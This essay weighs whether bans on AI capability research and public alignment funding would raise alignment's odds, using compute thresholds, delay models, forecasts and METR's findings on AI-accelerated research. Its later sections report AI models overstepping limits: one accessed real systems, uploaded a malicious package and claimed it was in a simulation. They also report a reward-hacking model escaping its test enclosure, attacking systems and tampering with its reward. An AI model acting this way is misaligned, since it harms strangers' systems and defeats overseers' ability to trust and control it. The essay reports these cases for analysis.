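# Could government regulation and a ban on AI capability research make alignment more likely to succeed?

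## What is being proposed, and how could a law change the odds?

Alignment means getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for very capable systems, but companies keep building more capable ones. Some people who fear the outcome want governments to ban research that makes AI more capable, set limits that tighten over time, and fund alignment research. Critics doubt that anyone could draft or enforce such laws, and some think the laws would make matters worse.

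### Alignment research and capability research

Developers train modern AI systems rather than programming their behaviour line by line. The training procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs score well on whatever the developers measure. To make a chatbot helpful, for instance, a company has people compare pairs of answers, then trains the model further towards the kind of answer they preferred. This works tolerably well as long as those people can tell a good answer from a bad one.

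*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the unsolved part of the problem is supervising systems that do things people cannot follow. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of the mental work that people do.) Current techniques rely on human supervision, so they fail with such systems. Suppose a model writes a hundred thousand lines of software overnight. A reviewer who cannot check them all can only reward code that looks right, so training teaches the model to produce code that looks right, whether or not it is.

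Part of alignment research is finding out when systems go wrong. Just as biologists study fruit flies because they are easy to study, alignment researchers build what they call model organisms, toy settings in which they can observe a real model misbehaving. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, this work can help answer whether researchers can get a model to show misalignment at all, how hard they have to try, and whether a proposed remedy works in a setting where they can measure success. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at the AI company Anthropic, values model organisms as "a testing ground for iteration". A remedy that works in a toy setting may still fail on a system that is smarter than its testers, which is one reason nobody can yet say the problem is solved.

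Capability research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same at lower cost. Designing a network that learns faster from the same text is capability research, while designing a test that catches a model giving false reasons for its answers is alignment research. The people doing the two kinds of work often share an employer, a computer cluster and methods. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) made fun of this arrangement by imagining oil companies and environmental campaigners as a single "fossil fuel community" whose members all go to the same parties. The comparison is a little unfair to alignment researchers, but it points to a real difficulty for lawmakers, who would have to separate by purpose two kinds of work that look much alike from outside.

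### Something a law could count

Purposes are hard to inspect, so many proposals rely on a physical quantity called training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A bill now before the US Congress would begin to apply at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second would need 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 317 years, to perform that many operations. Ten thousand such chips would finish in under twelve days. An inspector might notice that many chips in a building but could not see a researcher's ideas.

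A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. Its weakness is that better methods, known as algorithmic progress, let developers reach the same capability with less compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a commentary, estimates that the compute needed has historically fallen threefold each year. (Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human performance across most cognitive work.) If that rate holds, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train this year will take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ the year after, so developers could train increasingly capable models without crossing a fixed threshold.

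It also matters whether a rule is binding. A rule is binding when the people under it must comply whether or not they agree, and when some authority can detect and punish violations. This requires a definition of the forbidden act, a means of inspection, and a penalty that outweighs the profit from cheating. A company that voluntarily announces a pause can end it at any time. A pause here means a temporary halt to work on frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. A capability ban is a binding legal prohibition on some capability research or on building systems above a stated level.

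### The package and the quarrel over it

A short exchange of comments on LessWrong, a web forum with a long history of argument about AI risk, contains most of the dispute in miniature. One commenter, the proposer, begins with publicity: good videos would convince voters, and politicians who want votes would then regulate AI and fund alignment research. A critic replies that nobody knows which regulations would achieve the goal. Pressed for specifics, the proposer comes up with a package of three parts:

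- a ban on all research that increases AI capability, except research that brings alignment closer;
- a ban on creating AI systems with a capacity above some level X, with X falling gradually;
- a significant amount of government money for alignment research.

The main reason to forbid research, rather than only limit large training runs, is algorithmic progress. A limit on training runs would be much easier to police, but if researchers keep finding methods that need less compute, someone will eventually be able to train a dangerous model on hardware too ordinary to attract an inspector's attention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reluctantly supports restricting research for this reason, conceding that doing so is "normally a bad idea". Its drafters hope for a restriction that does negligible damage outside AI, even if it has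 to be fairly broad within AI. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues for a ban and adds that ordinary users would barely notice one, since they could keep today's chatbots and ChatGPT would just change less often. These statements describe what a good ban would look like, but drafting one is a separate task.

The LessWrong proposer does not say whether the "capacity" limit X, which would fall over time, is an amount of training compute or a level of capability. If X is training compute, lowering it on a schedule offsets algorithmic progress. For example, if the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year, cutting the limit to a third each year holds the reachable capability about where it was. (Policy writers call such a scheme graduated thresholds, a term that also covers several thresholds with stricter rules at each.) If X is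 a level of capability, lowering it would outlaw systems that were legal the year before, eventually including everyday chatbots. Supporters who promise that people can keep their chatbots therefore need either a compute limit or a capability limit that at some point stops falling.

Public money is meant to support alignment research during the extra time that the two prohibitions are supposed to provide. The critic worries that funding can increase the number of people with "alignment" in their job titles without producing progress on the central problem, because they work on neighbouring subjects such as racial and gender bias in algorithms.

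The critic's main objection is that the research ban, as the proposer words it, can't be written into law. A law needs a mechanism and definitions of which research it allows and forbids, and it applies in only one country. The critic adds that politicians are often quick to pass a law just to have done something, whether or not it does what the situation requires. The proposer grants that there are pitfalls and that lawmakers would need several attempts, but estimates that if the US government combined the ban with serious money for good alignment research, the chance of success would rise from 0% to 25%, leaving aside unforeseeable shocks.

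The 25% is a guess with no data, model or breakdown behind it. The 0% is equally suspect, because it implies that alignment cannot succeed without the law, which is a very strong claim to make in passing. But the critic has not shown that the package must fail. The one-sentence proposal lacks definitions because nobody in the conversation had drafted them, and a competent drafter might still be able to.

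### From a law to better odds

A law could change the odds of alignment by shifting two dates. Let *C* be the date on which someone builds a system capable enough to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned, and let *A* be the date on which researchers know how to align such a system. If the builders use what the researchers know, alignment succeeds when *A* comes before *C*, so the dispute is about the probability P(*A* < *C*). A capability ban is meant to make *C* later, while public funding of alignment research is meant to make *A* earlier.

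*Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment*, another Effective Altruism Forum essay, describes the same race between people building AI and people trying to align it, and concludes that "the actual enemy is time". This conclusion assumes that people will eventually solve alignment, given enough time and effort. That may be true, but describing a race does not establish it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes a more careful case. It allows that AI systems may come to do most or all of the alignment research, far faster than people could, but argues that the amount of time they had would still matter.

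Nobody knows when *C* is. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, which proposes a treaty, compares continued development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog, and argues for stopping soon instead of trying to stop at the last safe moment. The comparison supports stopping early if the danger is real and stopping sacrifices little. It doesn't cover what happens if others continue development.

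For a law to raise P(*A* < *C*), five things have to hold together.

1. The law passes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Agreeing with a sentence in a survey costs nothing, however, and a legislature has to vote for a text that costs somebody a great deal.

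2. Developers obey it. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* observes that the companies most concerned about safety are the likeliest to comply, so a poorly enforced pause mostly holds back the careful ones. Foreign developers are a harder case still. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* counts the lack of verification, the means by which one party to an agreement checks that another is complying, among the obstacles to a mutual moratorium.

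3. Obedience slows the dangerous work. A company can respect a compute threshold to the letter and still reach the forbidden capability through better algorithms. The gap would widen under recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The drafters of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* expect that this could compensate for restrictions on hardware.

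4. Alignment research uses the time. An extra five years is worth little if the researchers lack staff, money or anything suitable to experiment on. Astral Codex Ten notes that technical alignment work benefits from access to advanced models, which means that a law that delays *C* can delay *A* as well.

5. The side effects do not cancel the gain. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a moratorium would increase the chance of a sudden leap in capability that concentrates immense power in one or a handful of AI systems. A compute overhang could produce such a leap: chips and methods pile up unused while a limit is in force, and developers put them all to work when it ends.

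Because all five links have to hold, moderate doubts about each one compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each link has a 70% chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The chance that all five hold is then 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If each link has a 90% chance, it is about 59%.

The same arithmetic shows how much the proposer assumes in guessing 25%. The proposer takes the law as already in place, which leaves four links, and starts from a 0% chance of success, so if any link fails, the chance stays at 0%. If each link has an 80% chance of holding, all four hold 41% of the time, and alignment would have to succeed in about 61% of those cases to give 25% overall. At 70% per link, all four hold only 24% of the time, so even if alignment then always succeeded, the overall chance would fall just short of 25%. Someone who is confident about enforcement and alignment research can still defend the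 number, but they would need to defend each link.

This calculation also favors the law because it assumes that a failed law does no harm. If careful companies stop and careless ones continue, alignment may become less likely to succeed than it was before the law passed.

### Has any state banned the research?

Press reports up to 11 November 2026 show no state with a ban on frontier capability research in force, and the bills then pending were unlikely to produce one by December. Existing AI laws leave such research legal. The Standard reported that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act was in committee in both houses of the US Congress in early November. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British government rejected a ban that more than 70 members of Parliament had asked it to back. The closest thing to an exception is in Bloomington,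 Indiana, where the city council voted on 4 November for an ordinance whose central clause forbids anyone to distribute or deploy superintelligence there. The clause, reproduced in RedState's critical article *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (2026), does not mention research, and as of 9 November the ordinance still needed the mayor's approval. Its author, councilmember Dave Rollo, concedes in Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026) that the city cannot enforce it at present, because experts disagree about where the threshold lies. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, compares it to an ordinance against drugs that are "too strong" and asks how anyone would know. Rollo hopes that hundreds of other cities will pass the same ordinance and that legislators at higher levels of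 government will then have to take the subject seriously.

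## How much would extra time raise the chance of success?

The main argument for a ban is that it would give alignment researchers more time to finish before anybody builds a dangerously capable system. Companies are currently making AI more capable faster than anybody is learning to align it. Finishing late may be useless, because the makers of a misaligned system that can overpower them may not get a second attempt. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a policy group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this argument in calling for an international halt. It holds that nobody can create superintelligence safely until alignment research has made substantially more progress, and that the problem "may take years to solve".

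How much a delay would help depends on how many more years of research alignment needs. If dangerous systems are three years away, a one-year delay would turn failure into success if alignment needs four years, but not if it needs sixty. Nobody knows the true number, but one can assign probabilities to a range of values and calculate how much a delay would raise the chance of success.

### A worked example

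Suppose that alignment needs somewhere between 1 and 100 years of research at today's pace, and that it is as likely to need between 1 and 10 years as between 10 and 100. (Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. It suits someone who is unsure even of the order of magnitude.) If researchers get *t* years, with *t* between 1 and 100, the chance that they finish in time is

P(*t*) = ln *t* / ln 100.

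Suppose also that 3 years remain before somebody builds a system that could cause a catastrophe. The chance of success is then ln 3 / ln 100, or about 24%. Adding two years would raise it to 35%, and adding ten instead would raise it to 56%. If public money also doubled the pace of research throughout those 13 years, researchers would do 26 years' worth of work, and the chance would be 71%.

All of these inputs are made up, so the 24% is not a forecast. The shape of the curve is more useful. Each doubling of the available time adds 15 percentage points, so the early years of a delay help much more than the later ones. The first extra year adds about 6 points, and the tenth adds less than 2. This is encouraging if a ban could hold for a few years but not for a decade.

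The result also depends heavily on the range. Here is the same calculation for someone who thinks alignment is easy and for someone who thinks it is extremely hard:

| Research needed | Chance with 3 years | With 5 years | With 13 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 4 years | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 to 100 years | 24% | 35% | 56% |
| 10 to 10,000 years | 0% | 0% | 4% |

A ten-year delay gains 32 points in the middle row, 8 points in the easy case and 4 in the hard one. An optimist can therefore think a ten-year pause is hardly worth the trouble because alignment will probably succeed without it, and a pessimist can agree because ten years would help so little. The pessimist could instead ask for a ban with no end date. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think doom is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence soon,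 propose a treaty of unlimited duration, though they still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay.

The example flatters the ban, because it ignores both the lack of newer systems to study and the danger of a compute overhang.

### What forecasters guess

Some people who work on alignment have estimated the risk under different amounts of delay. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts possible futures by how much political will there is to deal with misalignment and estimates the chance of an AI takeover in each.

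| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available for safety | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years | 7% |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | 13% |
| C | The leading AI company | A lead of 2 to 9 months | 20% |
| D | A small group of staff inside the leading company | Very little | 45% |

The risk under Plan A is less than a sixth of the risk under Plan D, but most of that drop has little to do with time. The risk falls by 25 points between Plan D and Plan C, because the leading company starts to take the problem seriously and spends a lead of a few months on it. Extending those few months to a decade lowers the risk by another 13 points. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's numbers should want a long international pause, but should want even more to avoid a world in which the leading company doesn't take the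 problem seriously.

The plans differ in more than length. A world that can negotiate and keep a ten-year agreement on AI probably has more competent governments, better security and more money for safety than a world that can't. A law mandating a ten-year delay would not provide those advantages, so the difference between two rows does not show the effect of the delay alone.

These estimates are judgements, because nobody has data on how outcomes vary with the length of a delay before superintelligence. Greenblatt's 7% is a well-informed person's level of confidence after long thought. It has some value, but another well-informed person could say 2% or 60% without contradicting any observation.

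### The price of waiting

The discussion so far has ignored the downsides of delay. People who model when to launch superintelligence disagree largely because they count different downsides.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) weighs the risk from AI against other threats to human survival. An aligned superintelligence could protect people against dangers such as synthetic biology, so delaying it leaves them exposed for longer. Delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the other risks combined, and to raise it if the risk from AI is comparatively low.

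Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) expresses the trade-off mathematically. Let *h* be the chance per year that something other than AI destroys humanity, and let P(*t*) be the chance that superintelligence turns out well if it arrives after *t* years. The probability that humanity survives both dangers is about e^(−*ht*) × P(*t*). Waiting another year raises this probability as long as P grows by more than a fraction *h* of its current value during that year.

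In the worked example above, to which this rule applies, P grows at a proportional rate of 1/(*t* ln *t*), which is 30% a year when *t* is 3 and falls steadily after that. If *h* is 0.5% a year, the growth rate of P falls to *h* when *t* is about 51, so the best delay is about 48 years. Nobody knows *h* any better than they know how hard alignment is, but *h* would have to be very large before a delay of a year or two did more harm than good in this example.

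Binder was nonetheless surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. Sharing better safety techniques may therefore not always make the world safer, since some developers may respond by launching sooner.

Economists have studied other effects of delay, which Bostrom summarises in a footnote. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) suggests that humanity is advanced enough to build doomsday technologies but too poor to spend heavily on protection. If so, slower growth prolongs this dangerous period, and faster growth can improve long-run survival even if it adds risk now. Charles Jones (2024) imagines a planner who chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Stopping the AI means losing income, so the planner's choice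 depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to people who are already rich. If the AI can also reduce mortality, the planner will tolerate far more risk. By contrast, Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk, because so many future lives were at stake.

His 2026 paper drops those future lives and asks only what is good for people who are alive today. This changes the answer completely. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and leave everyone with the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Without superintelligence he puts the average remaining life at 40 years. If *x* is the chance that launching immediately kills everyone, then launching beats never launching, in expected years of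 life, whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or whenever *x* is below about 97%.

That number sounds extreme, and it is easy to misuse. It compares launching today with never launching, but most supporters of a ban are not proposing that we never launch. It also depends on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the same formula would give a limit of 33%.

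Bostrom finds that if the launch date can vary and safety work gradually reduces the risk, the best policy usually includes some delay. The best delay is typically less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. The longest delays come at intermediate rates of progress, because a long wait is unnecessary when progress is very fast and achieves little when it is very slow. If the risk is extremely high and safety work barely reduces it, the best policy is never to launch. Caring less about the distant future lengthens the best delay, because centuries of extra life then count for less, and so does risk aversion about one's own lifespan. Giving priority to the worst-off shortens it, because the old and the sick have the least time left.

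Bostrom's assumptions can also be applied to the worked example. A remaining life of 40 years corresponds to a yearly death rate of 2.5%, and P grows by 2.5% a year when *t* is about 15. The best delay is then about 12 years, compared with 48 when the only downside was a 0.5% yearly risk of extinction. The two calculations use the same technical assumptions about alignment and differ in whether an ordinary death from old age counts as a reason to hurry.

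The 2.5% figure seems to overstate the harm of a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.8% of a world population of eight billion. Bostrom's constant rate matches the average length of remaining life, but it puts too many deaths in the first few years. So even someone who cares only about people now alive has a stronger case for a short pause than his tables suggest.

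The paper annoyed many readers. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationism he finds in it abhorrent under present circumstances. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, predicts that people will informally quote it as support for going faster, despite its disclaimers. Bostrom apparently replied that he would not defend the paper's narrow moral stance as the correct one, but that it may be one component of a better view. He also warns, in an opening note to another forum copy, that the paper leaves out important factors, including how to minimise existential risk. I would therefore not use the paper to settle how long a ban should last, but it does show that a supporter of a very long ban must appeal to the interests of future generations or take a very gloomy view of alignment.

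Bostrom's more detailed model addresses when a pause should begin. He argues that before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on precursors of the systems that matter, and they make moderate progress. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it for safety research, so he expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fairly fast progress for perhaps another year, and diminishing returns after that. Under these assumptions, it is often best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. A ban on capability research today would instead add time before AGI, when safety research progresses more slowly. However, this conclusion depends on the assumed burst of progress, and on someone being able to stop when the commercial and military temptation to continue is greatest.

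He also considers safety tests that give imperfect evidence of how dangerous a system is. With such tests, the best plan is for developers to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than launch on a fixed date. This favours a ban that ends when developers meet some standard of evidence over one that ends after a fixed number of years.

None of these models includes the risk that the political agreement behind a delay will collapse as the delay goes on. The Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China jointly control AI development. They raise a shared limit on capability, pause in the mid-2030s when AI systems reach the level of top human geniuses, and plan to spend roughly ten years using those systems to solve alignment. They don't plan to wait fifty years, mostly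 because the deal would probably collapse first. Arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Hidden chips and cheaper training would also weaken the agreement. On this view, a pause is useful for a decade or two, even if alignment takes longer.

### How fast the window is closing

The worked example assumed that 3 years remain. The best public evidence on whether that number is shrinking comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. On 5 November 2026, it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which assesses how much AI is speeding up AI development at that company.

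METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with access to data on training, computing power and the test results of unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The work involved about two and a half full-time staff and fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number.

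METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On the index alone, the ratio is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup, and guesses that AI accounts for around 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants, but the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

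METR stresses that the estimate is shaky and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny reports that the index result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. The index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. On the other hand, the estimate could be too low if automating more of the research speeds up progress further.

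Outsiders cannot do much to resolve these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. He defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His worry is reasonable, but the redactions mean that legislators have to take METR's word for much of the evidence.

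A faster pace does not by itself make current models dangerous. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

More contentiously, Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress requires making researchers much more than twice as fast. Progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms, so she estimates that algorithmic work has to go 2 to 3 times faster. That work in turn depends on compute for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find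 as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about 10 times today. If the acceleration feeds on itself, she says, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She notes that her figure of 10 is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic employees reported in informal polls, but METR regards those polls as very weak evidence, so the agreement adds little support. Her extrapolation also assumes there are no bottlenecks. METR saw no sign of any that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this conclusion and says its understanding of bottlenecks changed several times during the project.

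The speed-up was larger than forecasters had expected. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt made his estimates of takeover risk before the larger speed-up was known.

In the worked example, doubling the pace of capability research would cut the remaining 3 years to 1.5 and lower the chance of success from 24% to 9%. If AI also doubled the pace of alignment research, researchers would still get 3 years' worth of work done in that time, and the chance would stay at 24%. The chance of success therefore depends on which kind of research AI speeds up more. METR measured progress on tasks with clear specifications, but much of alignment research is hard to specify or check, so it may lag behind.

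Extra time also helps more when timelines are shorter. Two more years raise the chance of success by 11 percentage points if 3 years are left, and by 18 if only 1.5 are left.

In his essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that "an extra year or two" would be valuable because safety measures could catch up. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes his appeal to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Amodei proposes outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry, and then cooperation between countries.

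The early years of a delay do the most good, so Amodei's modest request could achieve a fair share of what a much longer ban would, with far smaller downsides by Bostrom's accounting. But if alignment needs thirty years of research, a year or two will not be enough, and the slowdown he proposes depends on the cooperation of rivals who would profit from ignoring it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with it. Some legislators want something firmer. The day after METR published its findings, Representative Greg Casar of Texas posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, and Reason reports that he wants a short bill on it in the next Congress.

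## Can alignment research advance while more capable systems are off limits?

The calculations about added years assume that alignment researchers would get as much done in a year under a ban as they do now. Nora Belrose thinks they would get much less done. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, written for a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous, she argues that complex systems rarely work on the first try, so engineers improve them by repeatedly observing failures and correcting them. A pause in 2023 would have limited this process to models no stronger than GPT-4. She thought developers could already align such models quite well, so researchers would have spent the pause on a mostly solved problem.

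### The years before GPT-3

Belrose supports this with history. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy on LessWrong and occasionally ran toy experiments. She calls this period the last "pause" and thinks it produced little of value. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then the leading centre for theoretical work, has since admitted that its efforts failed, and she considers the core argument of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* badly dated. Plausible but false ideas also took hold because no experiment could refute them. She expects a new pause to bring another "winter" of this kind.

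Others in the debate judged the theorists less harshly. Daniel Filan replied that Bostrom got some things right and described something like the direction alignment research later took. Scott Alexander, who summarised the debate for Astral Codex Ten, concluded that Bostrom made some useful theoretical points but that most of his practical guesses now seem outdated.

The bigger problem with the comparison is that researchers before 2020 had no GPT-3, whereas researchers under a ban starting today would keep every existing model. Belrose's own case for optimism helps her opponents here. She points out that developers can read and alter every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. If that access is as valuable as she thinks, researchers should be able to keep learning from a fixed set of models for some time.

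A ban that holds could also help even if alignment research slows down. In the earlier worked example, a ten-year delay raised the chance of success from 24% to 56%. If researchers worked at half their present pace during those ten years, the chance would be 45%, and at a tenth of their present pace it would be 30%. If they made no progress at all, it would stay at 24%.

The freeze does harm only if something else also goes wrong. Suppose research runs at a tenth of its present pace during the ban, and a compute overhang cuts the time left afterward from 3 years to 1.5. Researchers would then do a total of 2.5 years' worth of work, and the chance of success would fall to 20%. Belrose expects an overhang. She also fears that researchers would come out of the pause with more false beliefs than they had going in, a risk this calculation doesn't include.

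### A pause just before the danger

One response is to pause later, as Bostrom's model also suggests. Astral Codex Ten describes a "surgical pause", which begins just before anybody builds a dangerous system. The right length depends on how far behind the less careful developers are. If Western companies are about to build a dangerous system and China is two years behind, the West can pause for slightly less than two years and still build it first. The leading company could do this alone by using its lead to work on safety, but it could pause for longer with help from its rivals or governments.

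The obvious weakness is that nobody may know when the verge is near or how long the lead is. Supporters recommend being very conservative about both.

Experience in 2026 suggests that developers are better at noticing dangerous capabilities than misalignment. In August, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might be able to carry out critical cyberattacks, and tightened its controls before release. But when OpenAI tried out a model designed to work alone for very long periods, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's existing tests had missed. They paused access, wrote new tests based on that behaviour, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access.

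This episode resembles a surgical pause on a small scale. It supports Belrose's view of how people learn, since having the new model allowed the staff to write the new tests. It also shows why a legislature would struggle to time a surgical pause. A law could use a capability test as its trigger, but an alignment test might not reveal a problem until after somebody had built and used the system.

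### What nobody yet understands about today's models

Belrose thought in 2023 that GPT-4 could hardly be much more aligned than it was. Some commenters on her essay replied that a deceptive system would also behave well towards the people in charge. Whoever was right about GPT-4, the models of 2026 clearly still have alignment problems.

Anthropic's investigation of its own models is a good example. In four incidents, Claude models taking cybersecurity tests gained unauthorised access to real systems. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python software comes from, and fifteen systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

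Anthropic at first took those statements more or less at face value. Its researchers then restarted the model from various points in the record, changing the evidence it saw each time. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also used interpretability, which means reading a model's internal workings instead of relying on its words, and found weak evidence that some of the model's statements did not match its internal state. A search through training data going back to the Claude 4 series found no single root cause.

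A developer with full access to its model and a strong reason to investigate could not fully explain why the model attacked strangers' computers. The investigation did not require a more capable model. Anthropic itself cites the difficulty of building tests that predict real behaviour as a reason to slow frontier AI development.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that a freeze could also have allowed. Much of today's training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a high score. Reward hacking means earning the score without doing the task. Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 task environments that were open to this kind of cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test enclosure, attacked other systems and tampered with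 its own reward. Neither the model before this training nor several public models misbehaved to the same degree. The researchers learned something useful about where misalignment comes from by retraining a model of a kind they already had.

Belrose's objection still applies to failures that weaker models cannot produce. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. If a model loses track of its task after an hour, researchers cannot observe how it would behave in the tenth.

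| Kind of research | What it needs | Under a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of how to specify goals or supervise stronger systems | No model | Continues, with fewer chances to test ideas |
| Interpretability | Access to the inside of existing models | Continues |
| Building tests and auditing tools | Existing models | Continues, but nobody can check that the tools work on stronger models |
| Causing known failures on purpose, or training them away | Existing models and permission to retrain them | Continues if the law allows retraining |
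| Supervising a system more capable than the supervisor | Two models of unequal ability, and eventually new frontier models | Continues in part |
| Discovering failures that first appear at higher capability | New frontier models | Stops |

Much published work falls in the middle of the table. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists, among other projects, an open-source auditing tool called Petri, a method of filtering training data, and an exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI assessed each other's models. A freeze would allow all three to continue. The bottom row may contain few failures, but they could be the ones that matter most, and nobody can tell in advance how many there are.

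### Ten failures and a team of AI agents

Existing models can also do some of the research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known problems, one at a time. The problems included deception, power seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The agents worked on small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

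Four agents first surveyed the literature on a problem. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the outcome, and the agents could read one another's results before trying again. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

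The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

A model that went from 60% to 80% would therefore have closed half the gap. For each problem, the researchers took the geometric mean of the shares closed on three to five tests, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero for the whole problem. This kept the agents from succeeding by excelling at only one test. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept one further test for each problem hidden from the agents.

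The agents made progress on all ten problems. Their best methods beat the untrained model on every hidden test, and the methods selected for further trials also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Results also improved on almost every problem in conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

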